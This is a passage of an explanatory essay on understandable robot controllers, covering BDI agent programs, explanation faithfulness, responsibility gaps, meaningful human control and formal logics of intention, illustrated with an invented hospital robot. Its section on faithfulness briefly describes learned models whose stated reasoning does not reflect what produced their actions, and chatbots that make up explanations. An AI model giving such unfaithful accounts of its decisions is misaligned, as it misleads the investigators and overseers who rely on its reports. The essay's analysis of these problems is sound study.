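# Robot controllers that people can understand: responsibility, explanation and formal logics of intention

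## What does it mean for people to be able to follow a robot's decisions?

A robot's controller is the software, often in several layers, that chooses what the robot does next and carries out the choice. A welding robot in a factory repeats movements that its designers fixed in advance, so anyone with the manual can tell what it will do and why. Robots that work unsupervised among people have to choose what to do as circumstances change, and their designers cannot list every choice beforehand. When such a robot does something surprising or harmful, the people around it want to know why. How well anyone can explain the decision to them depends heavily on how engineers built the controller.

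The computer scientists Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis argue for building a robot so that a separate program makes the important choices and keeps explicit reasons for them. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) write in *Verifying autonomous systems* that engineers care about what ordinary software does and when, but once software makes its own decisions, they often need to know why as well. This interests people partly because somebody has to answer for what a robot does. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) places that responsibility on the people who develop, deploy, use and maintain robots, not on the machines.

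### A robot in a hospital corridor

In an invented case, a hospital robot is carrying medicine to a patient when it finds the main corridor blocked. It turns round and takes a back corridor that runs past the wards. The noise wakes a patient.

The nurse on duty wants to know what the robot is doing there, whether the medicine will still arrive on time, and whether the robot will come past again. An engineer wants to know which sensor reading led the software to treat the corridor as blocked, whether that reading was right, what other routes were available, and whether the program counted noise near sleeping patients against a route. If the patient came to harm, an accident investigator would ask what information the robot had when it turned round, and whether that included the fact that people were asleep. The investigator would also ask which alternatives the robot rejected, who wrote the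 rule that ranked them, and whether the record of all this is complete.

Real users' questions vary just as widely. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written scenarios of robots doing housework, and collected 1,893 questions that participants would want the robot to answer. The largest category, at 21.4%, was about details of how the robot carried out the task. Self-described novices tended to ask about simple facts, such as what the robot had done, while people with more experience asked more about difficult situations and how the robot makes decisions. Why-questions, which are central to research on explainable robots, had the second-lowest average importance score. Participants gave the highest scores to questions about how the robot would handle a hypothetical difficulty and how it makes sure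 its actions are correct.

Most of the material showed robots succeeding at chores, so "why" may not rank as low with a patient who has been woken, let alone one who has been injured. Still, the result suggests that people need more from a robot than an answer to "why did you do that?"

### From sensors to decisions

A robot takes in information through sensors such as cameras, infrared detectors and motion trackers, and acts through wheels, arms and other moving parts. Most of the software closest to the hardware is feedback control, which measures the state of the machine, compares it with a target, and adjusts the motors to reduce the difference. In the hospital robot, feedback control would hold the wheels at a set speed and keep the machine a steady distance from the wall.

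*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) distinguishes feedback control, which makes a system follow a given target, or reference, from autonomous control, which decides which reference to use and, more generally, which goals to pursue. In a conference talk, *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, Fisher (2019) compares the two to an aircraft's autopilot and its pilot. The autopilot keeps to a path, holds the plane level and can plan a way round obstacles, while the pilot decides where to go, when to change route and what to do in an emergency. In the robots Fisher has in mind, a program takes over the pilot's job.

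The levels also work with different kinds of information. *Autonomous Systems Architectures*, a chapter of Dennis and Fisher's textbook, describes a group of satellites in which the control software handles numbers ("thruster fuel pressure is 65.3") and the decision-maker handles true-or-false statements ("a thruster is broken"). The chapter also describes a convoy of self-driving vehicles in which low-level controllers keep the distance between the vehicles. The decision-maker manages joining and leaving, and switches controllers when conditions change. If the wireless link fails, for example, it selects a controller that relies on sensors alone and needs a longer gap.

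Many engineers have written decisions and control as a single system, often as a hybrid automaton, which is a set of states that each have their own equations of motion, with rules for jumping between them. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) object that this mixes decision-making with control, making it hard to extract a high-level account of why the system took a decision. The textbook chapter has a similar criticism of subsumption, a design in which layers of simple behaviours run side by side and higher layers can override lower ones. Such robots are efficient, but their decisions emerge somewhere in the hierarchy, and the reasons for them are hard to isolate.

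### A decision-maker with reasons

As a remedy, Fisher and Dennis propose a hybrid system in which conventional feedback control does the low-level work and an agent program above it makes decisions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. *Autonomous Systems Architectures* defines such a program as one that bases each choice on reasons recorded inside it and can output those reasons when needed. *Verifiable Self-Aware Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis and Fisher, 2020) describes such agents as exposing the intentions of the whole system.

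Programmers usually write agent programs using three concepts from everyday talk about people: beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). A belief is something the program takes to be true about itself, others or its surroundings, and it may be incomplete or wrong. A desire is a long-term goal. An intention is a goal or plan the program has committed to and is now pursuing. For example, a person may want both to finish a report tonight and to go to the cinema, and the intention is whichever one the person settles on. Logicians have given all three terms exact definitions.

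None of this requires the robot to have a mind. In Gwendolen, the programming language that Fisher, Dennis and Webster use, beliefs are a set of logical statements, and an intention is a stack of things still to do, attached to the event that prompted them. This vocabulary is appealing because people already explain one another's actions this way. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a boy who opens a window. We can say he did it because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who was outside. Either explanation is enough, since the listener can easily infer the other.

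Plans link beliefs and goals to actions. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give a toy example. If the program's goal is to eat, and it believes that it has money but no food, it sets itself the goal of getting to the shop, buys food, sets itself the goal of getting home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. The hospital robot might have a similar rule. If its goal is to deliver the medicine, and it believes that the main corridor is impassable and the back corridor is open, it gives up its current route and commits to the back corridor.

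The program then contains the reasons for the detour, in terms close to the ones a nurse would use. Waking a patient is not among its goals. The investigator will care a good deal about whether it is among the program's beliefs, as an expected side effect.

Nobody seems to know how many working robots are built this way. In Luke Muehlhauser's 2014 interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher had only anecdotal evidence, because it is hard to see inside commercial systems. His conversations with aerospace and automotive engineers suggested that such designs were spreading. He was less sure about robotics, where he saw people adding a "governor", a component that approves or blocks the actions an existing controller proposes.

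### Where the readable part stops

Readable reasons in the agent program do not make the robot's perception or motor layers readable. The hospital robot's belief that the main corridor was impassable may well have come from a neural network that classifies camera images. *Autonomous Systems Architectures* allows for such components alongside the agent program. The program can report that it received the belief, but not why the classifier produced it. If the "obstacle" was a reflection in a polished floor, the program would give an accurate account of how it reasoned from a false premise. Likewise, the noise may come from a worn wheel bearing, which does not appear in any of the program's goals or beliefs.

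The opaque part of the system may be larger than it looks in the diagrams. Fisher told Muehlhauser that the aim is to keep the agent program as small as possible, because exhaustive mathematical checking of a large one takes too many resources. In his group's approach at the time, the planning components were in separate lower modules, and the agent program chose among the options they returned. So if the hospital robot's route planner never offered a third route, the agent program contains no reason for rejecting it.

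Fisher, Dennis and Webster assign mathematical proof to the agent program's choices, analysis and simulation to the control software, and physical testing to the hardware. They are open that their guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its overall effects in the world. They see a benefit in this restriction, because it separates a robot that knowingly chose a dangerous option from one that chose it because it had poor information about its surroundings. People judge each other in a similar way, asking whether someone considered the information they had and made the safest choice they could see. This is reasonable up to a point, but the outcome for the patient is the same either way, and a robot's poor information may well be where the engineering fault lies.

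### Controllers that nobody wrote rules for

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training. The kind now prominent in robotics is the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes the standard method, in which developers train the model on demonstrations, each a sequence of observations paired with actions. A hospital robot built this way might handle the blocked corridor at least as well as one with an agent program. But nobody would have written a rule about corridors, and an engineer inspecting the model would find no list of beliefs or goals.

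Some newer models write out a passage of reasoning before they act, which looks much like the explanation an agent program could give. People mean several things by following a robot's decisions, and distinguishing them helps show what the passage might be missing.

### Transparency, understandability, predictability and faithfulness

Araiza-Illan and colleagues define a robot as *transparent* when everyone with a stake in it can access the available information that bears on people's assessment of it. In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) found that others had used the word to mean that a robot doesn't pretend to be anything but a machine, that it reports how reliable it is, or that it alerts people when it behaves oddly. They themselves define transparency as a user's ability to request an accurate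 picture of the robot's goals, progress, sensor inputs and reliability, in a form that humans can understand.

*Understandability* means that people can grasp the information about why the robot behaves as it does, which is different from having access to it. A hospital could publish all of its robot's code and sensor logs without helping a nurse understand the robot. Even specialists may learn little from them. Fisher notes that reading a component's code can be a hard or hopeless way to understand adaptive behaviour. Understandability also depends on who is asking. Theodorou and colleagues warn that showing everything to everyone overloads users so much that the system becomes unusable, and they expect developers to want low-level detail that other users do not. For the nurse, a robot that announces "main corridor blocked, going round by the wards" may be enough. Araiza-Illan and colleagues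 favour simple signals like this over elaborate attempts to convey intent through a robot's movements.

*Predictability* means being able to tell what a robot will do next, which doesn't require understanding the robot. In an example from Araiza-Illan and colleagues, an onlooker can roughly foresee a heavy autonomous truck's next movement from its speed and direction while knowing nothing about its software. A nurse who has seen the robot use the back corridor five times can predict the sixth without knowing why it goes that way. Predicting failure matters too. The same roadmap compares two systems for working out where a vehicle is. One is right 99% of the time but never detects its own errors, while the other is right only 90% of the time but flags 99% of its failures. The vehicle would rely on an undetected wrong position 1% of the time with the first system and about 0.1% of the time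 with the second.

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what in fact produced the decision. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithfulness from usefulness, since a model's written reasoning may improve its performance without reflecting how it arrived at the action. In their example, a self-driving car changes lanes and cites a fallen tree. If the tree was the reason, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is removed from the scene. The same test applies to the hospital robot. Suppose a learned controller explains the detour by the blocked corridor, and the corridor really was blocked. If the robot still goes past the wards once the porters have cleared the corridor, something else produced the choice. Foutter and colleagues also treat agreement between words and movements as necessary but not sufficient,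 since the steps in between may have no basis in what the cameras saw.

An unfaithful explanation is dangerous because it can be clear enough to satisfy a nurse while still misleading an investigator. Agent programs make faithful explanations easier to produce because they store the beliefs and goals they used to select a plan. A report drawn directly from that record is faithful about the choice, though not about the perception behind it. Fisher calls this "explainability for free". If a hospital uses a chatbot to explain the robot's decisions but doesn't give it the record, the chatbot may make up an answer, a risk that Wachowiak and colleagues warn of for language models in general.

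## Why would an understandable controller make robotics more responsible?

An accident investigator could learn from a faithful record why the hospital robot turned into the back corridor. Whether anyone deserves blame for what happened to the patient is a separate question. Much of the case for understandable controllers rests on the claim that they help people answer it. That claim is hard to assess as it stands, because people use "responsible" for several relations between a person and a harm.

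### What "responsible" can mean

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. A worn wheel bearing is causally responsible for the noise if the robot would have been quiet had the bearing not been worn, and a porter who left a trolley in the main corridor is causally responsible for the detour. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) note in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that computer scientists often use "responsible" in this sense for the component that made a system fail.

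Baum and colleagues are concerned with a stronger notion, moral blame. They hold that a person is to blame for a harm when others can fittingly feel anger or resentment towards that person over it. Causing the harm is not enough. In one of their examples, someone turns on a light and electrocutes a neighbour through an unforeseeable combination of circumstances, and so is not to blame.

Under strict liability, the law may require a car's registered keeper to pay for damage the car causes even if the keeper is not to blame. Answerability differs from both liability and blame in that a person is answerable for a decision if others may properly ask for the reasons behind it. The manager who let robots use the back corridor at night may owe the patient an explanation, even if the choice was sensible.

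The Roadmap for Responsible Robotics, which came out of a 2023 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, accepts that a robot can be causally responsible for what it does, but is mainly concerned with the moral responsibility of people. Araiza-Illan and colleagues add the duties that come with a role or profession, legal duties, and duties to society and the environment. They use "accountability" for the ability to trace decisions, actions and changes back to particular people or organisations, from design through to maintenance. Their example is a remote software update that can significantly change how a vehicle drives. Baum and colleagues use the same word for blameworthiness, which is confusing because a decision can be traced to someone who is not to blame for it. For example, a hospital could trace the rule about corridors to a named engineer and still conclude that the engineer did nothing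 wrong.

Not everyone thinks the search for who is responsible should always end with a person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes legal personhood for some AI agents, such as those that keep running after their owner has died or whose owner is hidden behind shell companies. Responding to a similar suggestion in the University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), the philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss says that autonomy alone does not make a machine responsible. The machine would also have to be aware of the good and bad consequences of its actions and make independent decisions, and Hoffmann-Kolss doubts that current systems do. The case for personhood hardly arises for a hospital robot, which has an owner, a manufacturer and someone contracted to maintain it, but all of these parties may have a good excuse when something goes wrong.

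### The responsibility gap

The standard account of how that happens is Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which concerns machines that learn. Matthias says that with ordinary machines, people blame the operator if the machine worked as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer if it did not. On this account, responsibility requires control, and the operator gains control from the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is at fault.

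When machines learn, this arrangement can fail. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this information to choose its route. It falls into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the fatal choice depended on experience the vehicle gathered after landing. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child. Matthias says such cases create a responsibility gap, in which nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to take responsibility for them. Better engineering won't remove every such gap, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to be allowed to make some errors.

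Matthias notes that symbolic programs store their facts and rules explicitly, so people can inspect them and, if necessary, correct them. He says that nobody can look up what information a neural network contains or, more importantly, what information is missing. An agent program with written beliefs and plans is symbolic, so people can inspect a controller of this kind. If the hospital robot's plans never mention sleeping patients, an engineer can see the omission by reading the plans.

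A readable controller narrows the responsibility gap but doesn't close it. Matthias observes that autonomous agents operate out of their creators' sight, so people may discover a fault too late to intervene. And if the program gets its beliefs from a trained image classifier, the gap reappears in the classifier.

An obvious reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to sell the machine and somebody chose to use it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a self-adjusting lift without proper warnings, but treats this as separate from responsibility for a particular failure. Baum and colleagues take the reply more seriously, and answering it is one step in the fullest argument from responsibility to explanation.

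### From blame to reasons

In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, uses a system that ranks job applicants. It ranks April, a Black woman, too low to be considered, and her race and gender influenced the ranking.

1. When a decision made with the help of AI seriously wrongs someone, there should be a person whom others can fairly blame for it.
2. Often the only suitable person is one who receives the system's recommendation and makes the final decision, known as a human in the loop.
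3. A person is directly to blame for a decision only if they were in a position to know what they were doing, including the features that made it wrong.
4. If the system gives no reasons for its recommendation, the human in the loop is often not in that position.
5. So, in many such cases, the human in the loop needs the system's reasons.

Baum and colleagues want there to be someone to blame, both because people who expect blame take more care and because victims have a claim to justice. They compare April, who was harmed by a system that many people helped set up and use, with Berta, who was harmed by a natural disaster. Berta has nobody to be angry with, and it seems wrong that April should be in the same position. They admit that this is open to debate, since an explanation and an expression of regret might satisfy some victims, but they think these would not be enough in cases of discrimination.

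Baum and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop who makes the final decision is a much better candidate for blame than the people who developed or bought the system. Developers and buyers can be indirectly to blame for an outcome if it resulted from some earlier fault of theirs, but often this kind of blame doesn't apply. So many people may have handled a system that no one person's fault stands out. Even a well-tested system can go wrong when circumstances combine in an unusual way that nobody could have foreseen. Or the system may be the least biased one that anyone could build, in which case its makers did the best they could.

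That person still has to know what they are doing. If Herbert follows the recommendation of a system accredited by a trustworthy body, he knows that he is rejecting April's application but not that he is discriminating against her, so on this view he is not to blame for the discrimination. If the system reports that it gave weight to April's university, hobbies and postcode, Herbert may notice that the university is historically Black and become suspicious. The explanation doesn't guarantee that he will see the discrimination, but it helps him look for it.

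### When the person and the system disagree

Baum and colleagues then consider a harder case, in which Herbert has read the applications himself and put April in his top three, but the system leaves her out. His reasons are good but not decisive, and he knows that the system may have a hidden bias or may have detected a pattern he missed, such as that people with April's mix of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without the system's reasons, he can't tell which of them is right, so his choice is arbitrary either way. The system was supposed to be useful in disagreements like this one, since a recommendation he would have reached anyway adds nothing.

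Baum and colleagues accept that Herbert could side with whichever has been right more often, where good track records exist. In hiring they often don't, because it is hard to establish afterwards who the best candidate was.

Herbert's predicament is also why they prefer reasons to other kinds of explanation. To settle a disagreement with the system, he has to find its source. He and the system may believe different things about April, or they may agree on the facts but weigh them differently. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. Herbert might learn from a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have changed the outcome, that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. He still wouldn't know whether the system treated the bribe as cancelling the value of the Yale degree, as a mark against April's character, or both, and he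 might accept one of these reasons and reject the other. He would learn from an explanation in terms of reasons which facts counted for April, which counted against her, which cancelled others, and how much each one weighed.

This shows that reasons are more convenient than counterfactuals, but not that they are necessary, and Baum and colleagues don't claim that they are. A harder problem is where the reasons come from. Many systems contain nothing that people could read as a reason, so Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that gives similar recommendations for similar inputs, and taking the reasons from that. But these would be the simpler model's reasons, so Herbert could resolve his disagreement by weighing considerations that the original system never used, while feeling well informed. An agent program avoids this problem for the choices it makes itself, because it keeps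 a record of its own reasons.

### Robots that cannot wait for approval

Herbert's system makes a recommendation and waits. Some robots could do the same, and the argument applies to them almost unchanged. Suppose the hospital robot stops at the blocked corridor and asks a dispatcher for permission to go past the wards. If the message contains only the new route, the dispatcher may approve it without realising that it will disturb anyone. If the message also gives the reasons, "main corridor blocked, back corridor shortest", the dispatcher can see that sleep is not among them and refuse.

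A robot that asked permission for every action would be of little use, and one that is about to hit a trolley has no time to ask. Baum and colleagues doubt that responsibility can be secured for fully autonomous systems. They accept that a self-driving car may have too little time to hand a decision to a person, let alone explain it. If such cars prove clearly safer than human drivers, they say, it may be right to use them even though this leaves a responsibility gap, but they do not extend this to lethal weapons. They expect such exceptions to be limited, for instance to cases of extreme time pressure or very low stakes. However, many of a mobile robot's choices are too quick or too trivial for anyone to review, so in robotics the exception covers much of what the machines do.

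An explanation produced after an incident can reveal that someone was to blame, though it can't make anyone blameworthy who wasn't already, because it came too late to guide their decisions. If the record shows that the program believed patients were asleep and followed a rule ranking speed above quiet, the investigator can ask who wrote the rule and who approved it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares this with the way courts consider intent, circumstances and explanations when they assess guilt. An explanation also affects responsibility for later incidents, since a hospital that has read the record of the first incident can hardly plead ignorance over the second.

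Explanations at design time may do more. Baum and colleagues argue that developers and buyers escape blame largely because they could not have foreseen the harmful output. That excuse is much weaker when the decision came from a written plan that they could have read or checked automatically against every case in a model. On this reasoning, a readable controller makes people more responsible mainly by letting them foresee its choices before anyone switches the robot on. This applies only to choices that depend on the written plans, not to a classifier's mistakes.

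Philosophers have recently moved in this direction. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) consider software agents that take too many small steps for anyone to review each one without defeating the purpose of having the agent. Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. The person in charge writes down rules, values and limits in advance, and specifies when the agent must stop and ask. The agent works within these instructions. Afterwards the person inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the instructions.

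A hospital could treat its robot the same way. Staff might specify that it must avoid the wards at night unless the medicine is urgent, and must call someone if every other route is closed. If a patient woke anyway, the hospital could check for the four kinds of failure that the 2026 paper distinguishes. The staff may have left something out of the instructions, the instructions may have been mistranslated into a form the robot could use, the robot may have failed to comply, or nobody may have inspected the logs properly.

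The drawback is that, for fast, autonomous robots, an account from the people in charge may be the most that a victim can reliably get. The 2026 paper makes the person in charge answerable whether or not they were at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The 2022 paper, which has the same first author, held that answerability would help someone like April to some degree, but that April should also be able to blame someone.

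### Meaningful human control

A rival approach starts from control and doesn't require explanations. Diplomats and campaigners had been using the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates on autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives an account of it. The paper begins with a theory of ordinary responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. It then extends that process to include machines and arrives at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

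The first is *tracking*. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that matter to those reasons, so that it would have been different if the reasons or facts had been different. When hospital staff want patients to sleep, a robot that tracks their reasons takes a longer route at three in the morning than at noon, unless the ward is empty. In a well-known failure of tracking, a classifier correctly distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but did so by responding to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures.

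Tracking doesn't make a system good. To carry out an unlawful attack, a commander might knowingly use a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. The weapon is then under meaningful human control, and the commander is culpable for that reason. Engineers can sometimes achieve tracking without building a cleverer machine. They can keep a self-driving car under control by giving it a separate lane, away from the cyclists it can't handle, and a hospital could give its robot a service corridor.

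Later work on this account separates reasons close to the action from more distant ones. Baum, Kiener and colleagues retell an example in which a car responds to reasons to brake or give way, but not to the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The hospital robot could steer round every trolley and still defeat the purpose of keeping the ward quiet.

The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who cannot make responsible choices at the moment of the crash but is to blame because they decided earlier to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business,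 and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one has both kinds of understanding, so there is a responsibility gap. A robot's engineers and a ward manager could easily end up in the same position.

Neither condition explicitly requires an explanation of any particular decision. A test team could check tracking by varying the hour and the number of sleeping patients and watching where the robot goes. Training and licensing could ensure tracing. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this approach does not rely on explainability, but add that a human in the loop with access to reasons may be one way to achieve meaningful human control.

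The wolf example suggests that explanations are harder to do without than this implies. The classifier gave good results, but it relied on snow. The example comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, whose method for explaining classifiers, LIME, highlights the features that most influenced a result. Baum and colleagues use it to show how a reason can expose an error. Sufficiently varied tests would also have caught the error, but only if someone had thought to include a photo of a husky in the snow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require that a system's responsiveness be demonstrable and verifiable, and they say designers must not make it unduly difficult for users to check whether the system lets them do what they ought to do. A readable controller isn't necessary for any of this, but it makes all of it easier. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reports little consensus behind either explanation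 or human control as a solution to the moral side of the gap.

### Blame and the nearest operator

Making it easier to assign blame is an improvement only if the blame falls on the right person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when automated systems fail, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who often had little control. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

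One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full while the cooling water drained away. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error and paid less attention to the control room's poor design and the managers' skimping on maintenance.

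Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

Baum and colleagues can seem to recommend a crumple zone. They want a human in the loop partly because that provides an "easily detectable" candidate for blame, while Elish objects to the operator being so easy to find. They describe the operator in the Uber crash as the most salient candidate, though not the only one.

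In their defence, the condition on knowledge also protects operators. By their argument, a dispatcher who has an "approve" button but no access to the robot's reasons is often not to blame for what goes wrong. The danger comes when a hospital supplies the reasons and nothing else. A dispatcher with forty robots to watch and five seconds for each request would have little time to consider the reasons, but could still be blamed because the hospital's log would show that an explanation was on the screen every time.

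Understanding a controller's reasons helps only if a person has the time and authority to act on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that being in the loop does not amount to control, since a person may have too little information or too few options to influence what happens. Even accurate signals can mislead someone under pressure. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. As Elish recounts, the angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

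A good record may also help the operator. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of investigation had traced them to a software error, and the manufacturer was blamed rather than the technicians. Elish also mentions other differences, such as the technicians' inability to see that anything was wrong. But the case suggests that early, detailed evidence about the machine makes it harder to blame the nearest person by default. For a robot, that evidence should include what the operator saw, how long they had, and what they could have done about it.

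### Reliability

Some critics would say that attention to reasons is misplaced, and that engineers should concentrate on making robots that rarely go wrong. Patients care more about sleeping through the night than about getting a good explanation in the morning. Baum and colleagues concede much of this by accepting that there could be self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers but that nobody can answer for. The roadmap emphasises explanation, but it also recommends that an independent organisation examine a robot before release by physically inspecting it, testing it under normal and abnormal conditions, and reviewing its software and risk assessment.

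Matthias replies that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, errors can still occur, and the figure doesn't settle who is responsible for them. This is correct, but it doesn't show that responsibility matters more than the number of errors. A better reply is that reliability figures can hide the errors people most want to find. Baum and colleagues point out that a system can disadvantage one group while its overall statistics look unproblematic. A delivery robot could have an excellent record across a hospital and still wake the same few patients every night because their rooms are on the only alternative route. Anyone who could read the robot's reasons would find the cause sooner than by looking at its average performance.

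Engineers can often make a controller both reliable and understandable, since a readable program is also easier to test. Where they can't, they should usually choose reliability when the harms are serious. A hospital ought to choose a robot that injures one patient a year for reasons nobody can discover over one that injures ten for reasons anyone can read. It would then need some other way to do right by the injured patient. Baum and colleagues suggest that compensation may sometimes justify leaving a victim with nobody to blame.

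## How do formal logics define intention?

Someone investigating the hospital incident will want to know whether the robot intended to wake the patient or only expected to. People judge each other's intentions by intuition, but to judge a robot's, an engineer needs a definition that counts delivering the medicine as intended and waking the patient as unintended. Logicians have been proposing definitions since the late 1980s. They have had little trouble counting the delivery as intended, but have found it much harder to avoid counting the waking as intended too.

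### What intentions do

Most of these logics start from the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in a 1987 book that intentions cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs. He held that an intention is a partial plan that an agent has committed to carrying out. *Individual and Collective Intentionality* (Herzig and Lorini, 2009), a set of course lectures, lists some reasons why desires alone are poor guides to action. A person may want to marry Ann and also want to marry Beth, or may want something they believe to be impossible. People also lack the time to make a new plan whenever the world changes.

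Bratman gives intentions three roles. First, an intention poses a problem to solve. Once the hospital robot has committed to delivering the medicine to a patient, it has to find a route. Second, an intention rules out conflicting plans, so the robot can't agree to collect laundry from another building at the same time. Third, an agent with an intention keeps track of whether it is succeeding, and tries again if it fails. If the lift doors close before the robot gets in, it should notice that it is still on the wrong floor and call the lift again. A desire need not play any of these roles. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sketches a design along these lines for artificial agents, which have limited time and computing power for weighing their options.

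### Possible worlds

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque turned Bratman's theory into a logic. They offered it as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. The logic uses possible-worlds semantics, which describes what an agent believes by listing the situations the agent can't rule out.

In this logic, a possible world is a complete course of events, past and future, and can be thought of as a timeline. Suppose it is two in the morning, the robot's camera has reported an obstacle in the main corridor, and there are only four timelines to consider.

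| Timeline | What happens | Does the robot think it possible? | Has the robot chosen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The robot takes the main corridor. Nobody wakes, and the medicine arrives. | No | No |
| B | The robot takes the back corridor. A patient wakes, and the medicine arrives. | Yes | Yes |
| C | The robot takes the back corridor. A patient wakes, but a locked door stops the robot. | Yes | No |
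| D | The robot waits by the obstacle all night. Nobody wakes, and the medicine never arrives. | Yes | No |

The robot believes a statement if it is true in every timeline the robot thinks possible. It believes that the main corridor is impassable, since this is true in B, C and D. It has no belief about whether the medicine will arrive, because the medicine arrives in B but not in C or D. If the obstacle was only a reflection in the floor, the belief about the corridor is false, and timeline A was available.

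Choice works the same way with a smaller set of timelines. The robot chooses whatever is true in all the timelines it has settled on, here only B. Cohen and Levesque call this operator GOAL, but some later writers call it CHOOSE, which describes it better.

Cohen and Levesque add a *realism constraint*, which requires the chosen timelines to be among those the agent thinks possible. The robot can't choose timeline A while believing that the main corridor is impassable. The constraint is sensible, but it has the odd effect that the robot chooses everything it believes, because anything true in B, C and D is true in B. The robot "chooses" that the main corridor is impassable and that the sun will rise. It also chooses that a patient will wake, because a patient wakes in B. Choice is much broader than intention, so the logic needs further conditions to narrow it down.

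### From choice to intention

The definitions also use LATER p, which means that p is false now but will be true at some point. BEFORE(p, q) means that if q ever becomes true, p becomes true no later than q does. HAPPENS a means that action a comes next, and DONE a means that a has just finished. A semicolon joins steps in order, and a question mark turns a statement into a check that it is true at that point. The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". Let p be "the patient has the medicine".

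Cohen and Levesque begin with an achievement goal:

```
A-GOAL(p) = CHOOSE(LATER p) ∧ BEL(¬p)
```

In words, the robot has chosen for the patient to get the medicine and believes the patient doesn't have it yet. The second condition excludes things the robot is only trying to maintain, such as a charged battery.

A persistent goal adds commitment:

```
P-GOAL(p) = A-GOAL(p) ∧
            BEFORE( BEL(p) ∨ BEL(ALWAYS ¬p),  ¬CHOOSE(LATER p) )
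```

The robot can stop choosing the delivery only once it believes that the patient has the medicine or never will. It can't drop the delivery just because another errand looks easier.

Herzig and Lorini point out that this definition is too strict, because people also abandon a goal when the larger purpose behind it is gone. If the doctor cancels the prescription, a robot with this persistent goal would carry on, because the delivery is still possible. A second version of the definition therefore lets the agent drop the goal if some further condition, q, holds. Herzig and Lorini object that q is unspecified. This gap matters for a robot that has to explain itself, because q is the reason it would give for turning back.

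Cohen and Levesque then define two kinds of intention as special persistent goals. An intention to perform an action a is:

```
INTEND1(a) = P-GOAL( DONE( BEL(HAPPENS a)? ; a ) )
```

If the robot intends an action *a*, it is committed to having done *a* immediately after believing that it was about to do *a*. Requiring this belief excludes accidents. If the robot intends to enter the back corridor but skids into it on a wet floor, it hasn't carried out its intention.

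An intention to bring about a result p is more complicated:

```
INTEND2(p) = P-GOAL( for some e,
               DONE( [ BEL(for some e′, HAPPENS(e′ ; p?))
                       ∧ ¬CHOOSE(¬HAPPENS(e ; p?)) ]? ; e ; p? ) )
```

The robot is committed to having done something, e, that ends with the patient having the medicine. Just before starting e, it must believe that it is about to do something, e′, that will achieve this, and it must not have ruled out e as the way to achieve it. The definition uses two letters because the robot may not know in advance exactly which sequence of movements will result in the patient having the medicine.

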